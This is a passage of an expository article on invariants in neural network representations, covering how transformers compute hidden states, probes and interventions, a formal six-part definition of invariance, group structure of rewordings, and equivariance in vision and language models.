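# Invariants in neural representations: what stays the same when the input is transformed

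## Hidden states, input transformations and the idea of an invariant

A neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into vectors of numbers, called internal representations, and computes its output from them. An invariant is a property of these vectors, or a relation among them, that stays the same when the input changes in specified ways, such as rotating an image by a few degrees or paraphrasing a sentence. The topic belongs mostly to interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by examining its internals. Much of the recent work there concerns language models and changes in a text's wording, format or language that preserve its content.

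### One question on its way through a language model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, so the question "What is the official language of France?" becomes about eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the question mark. Words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German example in which 12 words become 27 tokens. Two texts with the same meaning can therefore have different numbers of tokens before the model has computed anything.

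The model then looks up a vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. From here on it works with a row of vectors, one per token, all with the same number of entries. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. A layer is one round of computation with two parts, a set of attention heads and a small feedforward network. Each part adds its result to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. The feedforward network processes every position separately. Attention is the only component of a layer that brings in information from other token positions, according to Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on transformers in an earlier draft of the same textbook (2025).

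An attention head works as follows. For the token at position i it computes a query vector from the current state, and for every position j up to and including i it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of query and key, suitably scaled, gives a score for each j. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights α that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values,

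head_i = Σ_{j≤i} α_ij v_j,

which a further matrix maps back to the full number of entries.

Because of the restriction j ≤ i, the vector at a position cannot depend on later tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", and a second version that ends in "wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but the vector at "it" is the same in both, at every layer, because the sentences differ only after that position. Only the vector at the last position can depend on the whole input. In the question about France, that position is the question mark. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the top-layer vector there by a matrix, which gives one score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. For the opening "So long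 and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin show a distribution with 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that".

The *hidden state* h(x) is the vector that a network computes for input x at a given layer and token position. Both must be specified, because an eight-token question in a 32-layer network already has 256 such vectors. The last token is a common choice. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) use it for their main analysis in *Invariant Features in Language Models* and compare it with an average over all positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies the same mathematical problems posed in several languages, also uses the last token of the prompt.

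### Geometry with three numbers

Three entries are enough to explain what researchers do with hidden states. Here are three invented ones:

a = (2, 1, 5), b = (2, 1, −3), c = (0, 2, 4).

A direction is a vector of length one. The dot product of a state and a direction, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far the state reaches along that direction. For example, state a reaches 2 along (1, 0, 0). A direction can also combine several entries, and a network may spread a property across several entries. In two dimensions, (0.6, 0.8) is a direction, and the state (2, 1) reaches 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along it. The part of the state that lies along this direction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), called the *projection* of the state onto the direction. The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to the direction.

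A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen vectors. A plane through the origin in three dimensions is an example. Projecting states a and b onto the plane of the first two entries gives (2, 1, 0) for both, so the projection removes the distance of 8 between them. State c projects to a different point, (0, 2, 0).

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes attention heads as reading from and writing to small subspaces of the vectors at each position. In the original transformer, these vectors had 512 entries and each head's value vectors had 64, so a head's incoming vector can change in at least 448 independent directions without affecting the value vector.

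*Cosine similarity* compares whole vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It is 0.90 for a and c and −0.49 for a and b. By this measure a resembles c and hardly resembles b, although a and b have the same first two entries. Which comparison to trust depends on what the third entry represents, which we can't tell from the numbers alone.

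A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives the standard form, logistic regression on a single vector, which takes the vector's dot product with a learned weight vector w and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. With w = (2, −1, 0), states a and b both get a score of 3 and a probability of about 0.95, while c gets −2 and about 0.12. States a and b get the same score because w gives the third coordinate zero weight.

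A successful probe shows that information can be read from a hidden state, but not that the later layers use it. To test whether they do, researchers use an *intervention*. They replace or edit part of a hidden state while the model runs, let the remaining layers finish the computation, and measure how the output changes. For example, replacing a's projection onto the plane of the first two entries with c's projection gives the edited state (0, 2, 5). If the model then answers as it would have for c, the later layers depend on information in that plane. Using b's projection instead leaves a unchanged.

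### Triangles, orbits and equivalence classes

In mathematics, an invariant is a property of an object that stays the same under transformations of a certain type. For example, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) has area 6. Sliding it ten units to the right and two up moves the corners to (10, 2), (14, 2) and (10, 5), but the area is still 6. Rotating or reflecting the triangle does not change its area either. Slides, rotations, reflections and their combinations are the rigid motions of the plane, and area is invariant under all of them.

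It is not invariant under everything. Double the length of every side and the area becomes 24, though the angles survive. To call area "an invariant" without naming the transformations is to say something incomplete. (The triangle's centre is a different case again, since it moves, but moves along with the triangle; mathematicians call this equivariance.)

The *orbit* of a triangle is the set of all triangles that rigid motions can produce from it. Two triangles in the same orbit are congruent. Congruence is an equivalence relation, which means that every triangle is congruent to itself, that the relation holds in both directions, and that if one triangle is congruent to a second and the second to a third, the first is congruent to the third. It sorts all triangles into non-overlapping groups called *equivalence classes*, which here are the orbits. An invariant is a quantity that has the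 same value for every triangle in a class.

The converse is false. A right triangle with short sides 6 and 2 also has area 6, but no rigid motion turns it into the first triangle, so area doesn't distinguish every pair of non-congruent triangles. A function that assigns the number 7 to every triangle is invariant under any transformation, but it doesn't distinguish any triangles. The three side lengths together distinguish every non-congruent pair, since two triangles that agree on all three are congruent.

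### From triangles to questions

For text, the objects are inputs and the transformations are edits. Dasgupta and colleagues pair the question about France with the rewording "Which language holds official status in France?" and with edits that change the meaning, including "What is the national currency of France?" A property that follows the meaning of the question should take the same value on the original and the rewording, and a different value on the currency question.

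The surface of the text pulls the other way. The currency question has five of its seven words in common with the original, each in its original place. The rewording shares only three words with it. Anything that depended mainly on which words occur would therefore put the original next to the currency question. The invented states from above can illustrate how a model might nonetheless keep the rewording and the original together:

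| Input | Invented state | Projection onto the first two entries | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the official language of France?" | a = (2, 1, 5) | (2, 1, 0) | 0.95 |
| "Which language holds official status in France?" | b = (2, 1, −3) | (2, 1, 0) | 0.95 |
| "What is the national currency of France?" | c = (0, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 0) | 0.12 |

In this toy model, the third entry varies with phrasing and the first two follow the topic. The projection and the probe's output are therefore invariant under the rewording, but the whole state is not. In a real model, researchers don't know in advance what each entry represents, and the relevant subspace, if there is one, will usually not be aligned with the coordinate axes.

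The orbit of the question would be the set of all its rewordings. The analogy with triangles is weaker here, because any number of rigid motions in a row preserves congruence exactly, while a series of small rewordings can change the meaning. Somebody may replace "the official language of France" with "the main language of France", and then with "the language most people in France speak". For a country whose official language few people speak, the same changes could produce a question with a different answer. So "means the same as", as people apply it to actual sentences, is at best an approximate equivalence relation. Researchers get around this by working with finite lists. Dasgupta and colleagues assemble 1,400 groups of sentences, each with one original, twenty rewordings of it and twenty edits that change its meaning. A list of this kind is a sample from an orbit, and its quality depends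 on the judgement used to compile it.

### Measuring invariance in vision networks

The idea entered neural network research through vision, where the transformations are literally geometric. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) wanted to judge a network's learned features without building a classifier on top of them. They were partly inspired by neuroscientists who had found neurons in the human brain that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry from different angles and at different scales, and even to her written name. These neurons were both robust to changes in the image and highly selective, and Goodfellow and colleagues took invariance to require both properties.

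Their measure applies to a single hidden unit, meaning one entry of a layer's output. They set a threshold so that the unit "fires" on about one percent of random inputs, and this share is the global firing rate G. Next they find inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible and transform them a little, for example by all rotations below 15 degrees. The share of transformed inputs on which the unit still fires is the local firing rate L. The score is S = L/G, so a unit that fires on 30 percent of the transformed inputs scores about 30. A unit that fires on everything has L = 1 and G = 1 and scores only 1. Dividing by G therefore prevents a trivial invariant, like the one that assigns 7 to every triangle, from getting a high score.

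Goodfellow and colleagues ran the test on synthetic striped patterns and on natural video, where the transformed input was the same patch of the picture up to five frames earlier or later. They expected deeper layers to be more invariant. This was true in stacked autoencoders, networks in which each layer learns to reconstruct its own input, but the gain from depth, though highly statistically significant, was small compared with the gain from tuning the training of a single layer. Deeper autoencoders also traded a little invariance to shifts for more invariance to rotation. They also tested a convolutional deep belief network, whose architecture has tolerance to small shifts built in. Its scores rose much more between the first layer and the second, from 15.2 to 23.0 for shifts in natural video and from 10.7 to 19.3 for rotation in depth. The rise for shifts mostly confirms that the measure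 detects the invariance built into the network.

None of these networks had units that tracked an object's category. When Goodfellow and colleagues scored units against the object categories in a standard image collection, every network did poorly. They expected later learning algorithms to do better and noted that the same measure could be applied to text. Researchers working on language models have since changed the method. They mostly study directions and subspaces instead of single units, and they lack a standard way to measure the size of a transformation. An image can be rotated by 5 degrees or by 15, but there is no agreed unit for how far a rewording departs from the original.

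### Why researchers look for invariants

*Invariant Atoms* (2026) starts from the observation that large language models often preserve meaning when the wording changes substantially, while comparatively small changes in meaning can shift their internal representations systematically. A natural hypothesis is that something inside the model stays the same when only the wording changes, and changes when the meaning does.

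Suppose a researcher claims that a certain direction in a model's hidden states represents the topic "official languages". If so, the reading along that direction should be about the same for both phrasings of the question about France, because rewording the question doesn't change its topic. If the reading is high for "What is the official language of France?" and low for "Which language holds official status in France?", the direction probably responds to the phrase "official language", the opening words, or something else about the phrasing rather than to the topic.

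This argument works better against a claim than for one, because even a constant function is stable under every transformation. A reading that stays the same under rewording must therefore also change when the question changes. The transformation must also suit the property being tested. Models plausibly represent tone and style as well as content, and the value along a formality direction should change when somebody rewords a formal question casually. Real transformations also rarely change one thing at a time. *Beyond Accuracy* holds the mathematical problem fixed and varies the language, but it does not attribute the resulting differences to language alone, because translation also changes the tokens, the wording and possibly the way the model represents the mathematics.

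Even if one direction is unstable, the model may still have a stable representation of the topic in another direction or layer. A model might also process two phrasings of a question separately until it reaches the answer. It would then answer both correctly, but a search of the earlier layers would find no common representation of the question.

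## The formal definition of an invariant

Nobody can check the claim "This model has an invariant for the topic" because it doesn't specify a layer or a set of transformations. The word "invariant" is also ambiguous. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers use it for several related but distinct things, from exact equality under a group of transformations to, in one case, "not changing very much". A checkable claim has six components, and leaving out any of them makes the claim ambiguous.

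### The six components

The first component is the *hidden state* h(x). A different layer or token position gives a different h, and therefore a different claim.

The *readout* φ is a function that computes a property from the hidden state h(x). It may return a number, such as a probe's score, or a vector, such as a projection onto a subspace. An invariance claim is only about φ(h(x)), so the rest of the state may change. The claim is strongest when φ returns the whole state, because if the state stays exactly the same, so does everything computed from it.

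The *transformation family* T is the set of changes under which something supposedly stays the same. Each t in T turns an input x into another input t(x). The *set of inputs* D contains the inputs for which the claim should hold. Specifying D matters because learned invariance can fail on inputs unlike the training data. Lyle and colleagues found this in networks trained on transformed copies of the training data, a standard way of teaching a network to ignore a transformation.

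The *distance* d measures how far apart two values of the readout are. For numbers, d can be the absolute difference. For vectors there are several options, but several arguments below require one that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third. One minus cosine similarity doesn't satisfy it. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two steps of 45 degrees measure 0.29 each, while the direct step from 0 to 90 degrees measures 1.

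The *tolerance* ε is the largest change that still counts as staying the same. With it, the condition reads

d(φ(h(t(x))), φ(h(x))) ≤ ε for every x in D and every t in T.

Applying any transformation in T to any input in D changes the readout by at most ε.

A constant readout meets this condition for every network, family and tolerance. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015) made the same observation about image representations in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, and it led them to add a second requirement. The definition here needs one too: φ must take clearly different values on inputs of different content, where "content" means whatever property the invariant supposedly tracks. For stated pairs x and y that differ in content,

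d(φ(h(x)), φ(h(y))) > δ.

Setting δ = 4ε ensures that the values for any two phrasings of one question are closer together than the values for any phrasings of two different questions. Every transformed version of x has a value within ε of the value for x, so the values for two versions of x are within 2ε of each other. If the values for x and y are more than 4ε apart, the values for a version of x and a version of y are still more than 2ε apart. A smaller δ still excludes constants but lets the groups of values for different questions overlap.

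Anselmi and colleagues also require a representation to be *selective*, meaning that it gives two inputs the same value only when one is a transformation of the other. A readout that separates questions about official languages from questions about currencies satisfies the condition above for those pairs, but it isn't selective if it gives the same value for questions about France's official language and Spain's. Most properties that researchers look for in language models, such as topic or sentiment, are meant to be coarse in this way, so full selectivity would be the wrong requirement for them.

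### A worked example

Let D contain two questions, x about the official language of France and y about its currency, and let T contain two ways of rewording them, t₁ and t₂. The six hidden states are again invented, but this time their first two entries change slightly under rewording, as they would in a trained network. The tolerance is 0.5.

| Input | Hidden state | φ₁ = 2 × first entry − second | φ₂ = third entry | φ₃ = 7 |
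|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (2.0, 1.0, 5.0) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7 |
| t₁(x) | (2.1, 0.9, −3.0) | 3.3 | −3.0 | 7 |
| t₂(x) | (1.9, 1.0, 1.0) | 2.8 | 1.0 | 7 |
| y | (0.0, 2.0, 4.0) | −2.0 | 4.0 | 7 |
| t₁(y) | (0.1, 2.0, −2.0) | −1.8 | −2.0 | 7 |
| t₂(y) | (0.0, 2.1, 0.5) | −2.1 | 0.5 | 7 |

Rewording changes φ₁ by at most 0.3, which is within the tolerance, and its values for the two questions differ by 5.0, well over 4ε = 2. So φ₁ meets both conditions. The second readout fails because it changes by 8 between x and t₁(x), which exceeds the tolerance. The third never changes, but it is trivial because it gives both questions the same value.

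Dividing φ₂ by 100 reduces its largest change from 8 to 0.08, so it easily passes the first condition even though the network has not improved. The division also shrinks the gap between the two questions from 1 to 0.01, which the second condition detects. A tolerance alone is therefore not very informative, since anyone can meet it by rescaling. The ratio of the gap to the largest change is more informative because rescaling does not affect it. This ratio is about 17 for φ₁, and 1/8 for φ₂ both before and after the division.

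### Relative to a family, and between states

An invariant holds only relative to T. Suppose we add a third transformation, t₃, which translates x into German, and the state for the translated x is (1.0, 1.5, 2.0). The first readout then gives 0.5 instead of 3.0, so it is invariant under {t₁, t₂} but not under {t₁, t₂, t₃}, although neither the network nor the readout has changed.

Adding transformations can only remove invariants. The condition sets one requirement for each pair of an input and a transformation, so if T is part of T′, a readout that meets every requirement for T′ also meets every requirement for T. Enlarging D can also only remove invariants, while raising ε can only add them. So a claim of invariance under a small family of transformations may be weak. Many readouts will be invariant to replacing "big" with "large", but far fewer will be invariant to every rewording a person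 could think of.

Felix Klein made this dependence the organising principle of geometry in 1872, in a text available in English as *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry* (Klein, 2008). For Klein, a geometry is the study of whatever a chosen group of transformations leaves unchanged, and the choice of group is arbitrary. A more comprehensive group preserves only some of the properties, but the others can be recovered as relations between the figure and some further object. For example, if the only transformations allowed are rotations about a fixed point P, the distance from a triangle's corner to P never changes. If slides are allowed too, sliding the triangle alone changes that distance, but it stays constant if P counts as part of the figure and slides with it.

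"Relational" also has a separate sense, in which the readout takes several hidden states and expresses a relation among them. Let p = (2, 1, 5) and q = (0, 2, 4) be the states for two inputs, and suppose that a transformation adds (1, 1, −6) to every state. The new states are (3, 2, −1) and (1, 3, −2). Every entry has changed, but the difference p − q is still (2, −1, 1), so a readout that returns this difference is an exact invariant.

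With several states, we must also specify whether one transformation acts on all the inputs together or each input may undergo its own. If only the first input changes in this example, the difference becomes (3, 0, −5), so it is no longer invariant. Translating a set of sentences into German is a joint transformation, while rewording each sentence at random changes each one separately. Relations that stay the same under such separate changes are much rarer.

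*Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (Bloem-Reddy and Teh, 2019) discusses reorderings of lists, which give simple examples of readouts that take many elements at once. Reordering the list (3, 1, 2) can change the number at any position, but the sorted list (1, 2, 3) and the count of how often each value occurs are invariant. The average of the hidden states at all token positions is also invariant when those vectors are reordered. It isn't invariant when the words are reordered, because the network then computes different vectors.

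The two senses of "relational" are distinct. The area of a triangle is relative to the rigid motions but involves only one figure, and the probe score φ₁ likewise involves only one state. A relation between states is always relative to a family of transformations, so it is relational in both senses.

### Orbits as single objects

One can treat all the objects that the transformations connect as a single object, instead of asking which properties survive a transformation. *Invariances in Physics and Group Theory* (2013) quotes Hermann Weyl's summary of Klein, in which figures that the group carries into one another "are to be considered as the same". Mathematicians call the result a *quotient*, a new set with one member for each orbit. For example, all triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5 become one member of the quotient by rigid motions, wherever they are on the page.

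An exact invariant is then a function on the quotient. It assigns a single value to each orbit, regardless of which member of the orbit is given. It is selective, in the sense of Anselmi and colleagues, if no two orbits share a value.

Bloem-Reddy and Teh use the older statistical term *maximal invariant* for a function that is both invariant and selective, meaning that it takes equal values on two inputs exactly when they lie in the same orbit. For example, three coin tosses have eight possible sequences, which form four orbits under reordering: one sequence with no heads, three with one head, three with two, and one with three. The number of heads is a maximal invariant. "At least one head" is also invariant, but it takes the same value on three of the orbits, so it is not maximal. The result of the first toss is not invariant, because heads-tails-tails and tails-heads-tails lie in the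 same orbit but have different first tosses.

The number of heads determines whether there was at least one. In general, every exact invariant is a function of a maximal invariant, because a maximal invariant identifies the orbit and an invariant depends only on the orbit. Bloem-Reddy and Teh prove a version of this for random outputs. Under mild technical conditions, and if the transformations leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged, the probabilities of the output are invariant if and only if one can write the output as f(η, M(x)), where M is a maximal invariant and η is random noise independent of x.

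Enlarging T never creates a new invariant, but it can make an existing one maximal. For example, the three angles of a triangle are invariant under rigid motions but not maximal, because a triangle and a copy twice its size have the same angles. If T also includes changes of size, area is no longer invariant. The angles still are, and they are now maximal because any two triangles with the same angles can be transformed into each other.

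For rewording, a maximal invariant would be a function that gives two texts the same value exactly when they mean the same. Assigning each meaning its own number defines such a function but doesn't help in practice. A useful version would have to compute the value from the hidden state, so it could distinguish only texts whose hidden states differ. In the two sentences about the chicken and the road, for example, the vectors at "it" are identical, so no readout at that position can tell the sentences apart, though a readout at the last token might.

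### Does rewording form a group?

Treating orbits as non-overlapping classes relies on algebraic properties that rotations have. A rotation by 30 degrees followed by one of 40 is a rotation by 70, doing nothing counts as a rotation by 0, and a rotation by −30 undoes a rotation by 30. A set of transformations is called a group if it has these properties and if grouping the steps differently doesn't change the result. Inverses matter most here. Suppose that one transformation, g, turns x into z and another, g′, turns y into the same z. Then applying g followed by the inverse of g′ turns x into y. This is why, as *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) puts it, two orbits with one point in common "are identical everywhere". Klein's first definition of a group omitted inverses, and a footnote in the English edition adds them.

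Rewordings don't form a group, because they often have no inverse. Changing "The committee approved the plan" to "The plan was approved" removes the committee, and a reader who sees only the second sentence can't recover the first. Even a rewording that loses nothing can send two different inputs to the same output. "What is the official language of France?" and "Which language holds official status in France?" might both become "Name France's official language", and a function from texts to texts can map that back to only one of them. Anselmi and colleagues mention images of an object rotating in three dimensions, which don't form a group of image transformations either, since a photograph of the front of a house, for example, doesn't determine what the back looks like.

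The definition above still applies, because it doesn't require T to be a group. It needs only a list of pairs, each with an original and a changed version. But without a group, the sets of reachable texts are no longer guaranteed to be either identical or disjoint, and some convenient constructions no longer work. Lyle and colleagues describe one that evaluates any readout on every transformed version of the input and averages the results. For an image and its four quarter turns, this gives an exact invariant, because turning the image first only changes the order of the four numbers. The rewordings of a rewording, however, are a different list from the rewordings of the original, so the average changes.

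Averaging can also destroy the content. In the table, the mean of φ₂ over the three phrasings is 1.0 for the language question and 0.83 for the currency question. If the three phrasings count as one closed class, the average is the same for every phrasing of a question, but it barely separates the two questions.

Tolerance causes a separate problem, even if every rewording has an inverse. Let ε be 0.05 and let a readout take the values 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08 on three successive rewordings. The first two count as the same, and so do the last two, but the first and the last don't. "The same within ε" is therefore not transitive, so it doesn't sort inputs into classes. After ten steps of at most 0.05 each, the triangle inequality guarantees only that the total change is at most 0.5, ten times the tolerance. The change may be smaller because steps can cancel, but the condition allows the full 0.5.

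One could round the readout, say to one decimal place, and require the rounded values to be equal. Equality is transitive, but rounding separates 1.049 from 1.051 and treats 0.951 and 1.049 as the same. One could instead include every chain of rewordings in T as a single transformation, so that ε limits the total change in the readout from its value on the original. This claim is coherent but much stronger, and it is probably false for most useful readouts, because a chain of small rewordings can change what a question asks. The usual finite lists avoid the issue by comparing each rewording with one original. The readouts for any two rewordings in such a list can then differ by at most 2ε.

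### Mappings that undo themselves

Theorists of language models sometimes assume the algebraic properties of a transformation instead of testing them. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) define an *invariance mapping* Φ as a change to the prompt that leaves an ideal model's output the same, except for differences that don't matter for the task. Their examples include paraphrasing and turning a sentence into the passive. They assume throughout the paper that applying Φ twice returns the original prompt, so Φ(Φ(x)) = x.

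Under this assumption, prompts form pairs, though an occasional prompt is its own partner. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of 0.9 on one phrasing of the question about France and 0.5 on the other, and the two phrasings are equally common. The nearest model by squared distance that assigns both phrasings the same probability gives 0.7 to each. If an ideal model would also assign them the same probability, this correction reduces the total squared error for "French" by 0.08, whatever the ideal probability is. Mohri and colleagues prove a general form of this result for a wide class of distance measures. When the measure is curved enough, the guaranteed improvement is larger the more the two original answers differ.

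They say that many of the results carry over to mappings that return to the start after a finite number of steps, and that one could start more generally by dividing all prompts into equivalence classes. A quarter turn of an image, another of their examples, fits the first extension because four turns restore the image. Negation, which they also list, fits less well. Negating a statement twice restores it, but negating it once should reverse the verdict on whether it is true, so the output generally shouldn't stay the same.

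Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) test the assumption empirically in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had language models paraphrase a human-written text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Their score is one minus the average edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1, between each text and the text two rounds earlier. A model would score 1 if each paraphrase reversed the previous one, or if it merely copied its input. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The models were not just copying, because texts two rounds apart resembled each other more than consecutive ones did. The chains settled into an alternation between two groups of similar wordings.

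Wang and colleagues also measured how probable the previous text was, given its paraphrase. At first the step back was improbable compared with the step forward, but after several rounds the two were almost equally probable. The self-inverse assumption therefore roughly describes a model that has been paraphrasing its own output for a while. It poorly describes the first step away from a human sentence, which is the step that most tests of invariance use. In one of their chains, a sentence about 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition" turned into one about a majority "dominating the minority", then changed little. The two phrases differ in meaning, even though the opposition and the minority are usually the same people.

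Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the fact that a text is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. This makes the paraphrase relation symmetric, but it doesn't follow that a particular function that maps one text to another also maps the second back to the first. Mohri and colleagues could drop the function and keep only the classes, as they suggest, but they would still need the classes to be exact. In the chain from "official language" to "language most people speak", a rule that requires equal answers across every link also requires them at the two ends, even where the correct answers differ.

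### Worst case, average and distribution

The condition as stated is a worst-case one, so a single pair of input and transformation with a change above ε violates it. A weaker version limits the average change over inputs and transformations. Suppose a readout doesn't change in 99 of 100 cases and changes by 10 in the last. The average change is 0.1, so with ε = 0.5 the readout meets the average version but exceeds the worst-case limit by a factor of twenty. An average of 0.1 means that at most a fifth of the cases can change by 0.5 or more, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular case changes by less than that.

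The average is enough for describing how a model usually represents a topic, but somebody who relies on a probe to catch dangerous requests needs to know the worst case, particularly if other people can choose the wording. A sample cannot establish the worst case when T is open-ended, because the largest change among twenty rewordings is only a lower bound on the largest change among all of them. Training on transformed copies also leaves a gap between the average and the worst case. Lyle and colleagues explain that it minimises the average loss over the transformations, which in general does not produce an invariant function.

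A third version, in its weakest form, requires only that the readout's values over all of D have the same distribution before and after the transformation. Every individual value can still change. For example, if a readout is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half, and rewording swaps the two values, the distribution stays the same even though the readout is wrong about every reworded input.

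Bloem-Reddy and Teh use a much stronger distributional notion, which requires the output to have the same probability distribution given x as given the transformed x, for each input x. This notion is appropriate whenever the thing being compared is random. If a model answers "French" with probability 0.7 and something else with probability 0.3 on both phrasings of a question, its behaviour is exactly invariant in this sense. But if we sample one answer to each phrasing independently, exactly one of them will be "French" 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A hidden state is normally deterministic once the text is fixed, so for most readouts the worst-case and average versions are the ones that matter.

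### Should invariants be relational structures?

The definition does not specify what φ computes. Kumar and Schrater (2025) argue in *Structured Representation* that it should. They say that people interpret a situation through abstract knowledge before they act on it, and that this knowledge consists of relations. They conclude that invariant representations, because they are supposed to capture what is stable and transferable, must also lie in the structure of relations rather than in representations of individual objects.

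Their proposal starts from a table R that records which things stand directly in relation to which. If a box can contain a key and the key opens a door, R has an entry from box to key and another from key to door. Chaining the two gives a path from box to door. The *closure* R* adds every such path, however long:

R* = R ∪ R² ∪ … ∪ Rⁿ,

where n is the number of things and each power stands for one more link in the chain. The algebra behind this, a closed semiring, has one operation for choosing between alternatives, one for chaining, and one for closure. Kumar and Schrater then use a standard decomposition of matrices, the Jordan form, to cut the structure into blocks. Each block is a chain with an entry and an exit, and these blocks are their invariants. Connectors lead from one block to another.

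The demonstration uses a simulated maze of nine rooms with keys, boxes, balls and locked doors. The analysis yields blocks and the largest set of items in which no item can reach another. These items correspond to the locked doors, where an agent has to leave one chain of reasoning and enter the next.

This is partly right. In the example of p and q, a relation stayed constant while every entry of both states changed, and a researcher who examined only single states would miss it. Kumar and Schrater also recognise that a representation can become so insensitive to irrelevant variation that it loses relevant information, which is a milder form of the triviality problem. But the "must" doesn't follow. Knowledge may well consist of relations, and a network may still have a direction along which a single hidden state gives a stable reading of the topic. The concept of an invariant allows this,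 as φ₁ illustrates, and whether a network has such a direction is an empirical question.

The maze demonstration shows that the algebra can divide a known set of relations into interpretable parts. It doesn't settle the matter either, because Kumar and Schrater computed the relations in advance from the maze's objects and rules. The demonstration has no trained network whose hidden states could be stable or unstable, and it doesn't test anything under a family T.

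The number and sizes of the Jordan blocks are the same in every coordinate system, but which items belong to which block can be arbitrary. Suppose that a leads to b and also to c, and that there are no other relations. The decomposition has one block of size two and one of size one, but b and c play identical roles, so a could be paired with either.

Closure is also sensitive to small errors, for much the same reason that approximate sameness is not transitive. If two separate chains of five items each are joined by one false link, from the end of the first to the start of the second, R has one wrong entry out of 100. R* has 25, because every item in the first chain reaches every item in the second. If a network represented the relations almost correctly under every rewording, R could pass with a tolerance of one entry while R* failed badly.

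The proposal can still be made testable. Let φ take the hidden states for two objects in a description of the maze and return 1 if a probe detects a direct relation between them, and 0 otherwise. Applying φ to every pair gives a table R for the original description and another table for each rewording. The network has a relational invariant in the sense defined here if these tables agree within a stated number of entries, and if the table changes when the description places a key in another room.

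## Three notions that are confused with invariance: equivariance, stable outputs and independence of coordinates

An invariance claim is a claim that a readout of the hidden state stays the same under a particular change to the input. Researchers also use the word, or words close to it, for networks whose hidden states change in a regular way, for models that keep giving the same answer, and for findings that don't depend on how one labels the axes of the representation space. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

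### Equivariance

A representation is equivariant under T if every transformation t has a matching map ρ(t) of the representation space such that

h(t(x)) = ρ(t) h(x) for every x in D.

The map ρ(t) may depend on t but not on x. If ρ(t) is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, the equation becomes h(t(x)) = h(x). Exact invariance of the whole state is therefore a special case of equivariance.

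Suppose that a small network gives each picture a state with two entries, and that turning the picture by an angle θ turns the state by the same angle:

ρ(θ)(a, b) = (a cos θ − b sin θ, a sin θ + b cos θ).

A quarter turn takes the state (a, b) to (−b, a), so a picture with the state (3, 1) gets the state (−1, 3). Turning the same picture by 30 degrees gives about (2.10, 2.37). Both entries change, but the length of the state is always √10, so length is an invariant readout. The first entry alone is neither invariant nor equivariant. Another picture, with the state (3, −2), gets (2, 3) after a quarter turn. The same first entry, 3, becomes −1 for one picture and 2 for the other, so no rule that uses only the first entry can predict both.

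An invariant state contains no information about how far the picture was rotated. The equivariant state above keeps this information in its direction, but its length is the same for every rotation. A network can therefore have an invariant readout, such as this length, without discarding that information.

Equivariance also occurs with text. If translation into German added the same vector to every hidden state, ρ would be a shift. Rewordings that turn two different texts into the same text are harder to describe this way, because ρ would have to map two different states to one, and no rotation or other reversible map can do that.

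Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) measured equivariance in vision systems in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They pointed out that it is uninformative to show only that some map takes an image's representation to that of the transformed image. If no two images share a representation, such a map always exists, because one can recover the image, transform it and compute the representation again. They therefore looked for a simple map, preferably linear, that works for every image.

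For some representations the map is known in advance. Hand-designed histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) divide a picture into cells and record the strength of edges in each direction. Mirroring the picture swaps the left and right cells and, within each cell, swaps the mirrored edge directions, so ρ is an exact reordering of the entries. In other cases Lenc and Vedaldi fitted a matrix A and a vector b so that Aφ(x) + b came close to φ(gx), where φ is the representation and g the transformation. Even for a grid of five by five HOG cells, the map had about a million parameters and there were only 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Allowing only a few non-zero entries in each row of A worked much better, as expected if the true map is close to a reordering.

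For convolutional networks, Lenc and Vedaldi modelled the effect of an image transformation with a map that moves each feature to its new place in the image grid and adjusts the values there with a small bank of fitted filters. In some cases, judging the map by whether the remaining layers still classified the image correctly worked better than judging it by whether the features matched. The classification criterion is more lenient because the map has to preserve only what the later layers use. They report that the features in most layers change in an easily predictable, roughly linear way, and that invariance increases with depth.

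The distance between the fitted matrix and the identity matrix then measures invariance. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) lists drawbacks of this measure: it covers only affine maps (a matrix followed by a shift), requires a separate optimisation for each layer, and gives a number that is hard to interpret.

### Stable outputs

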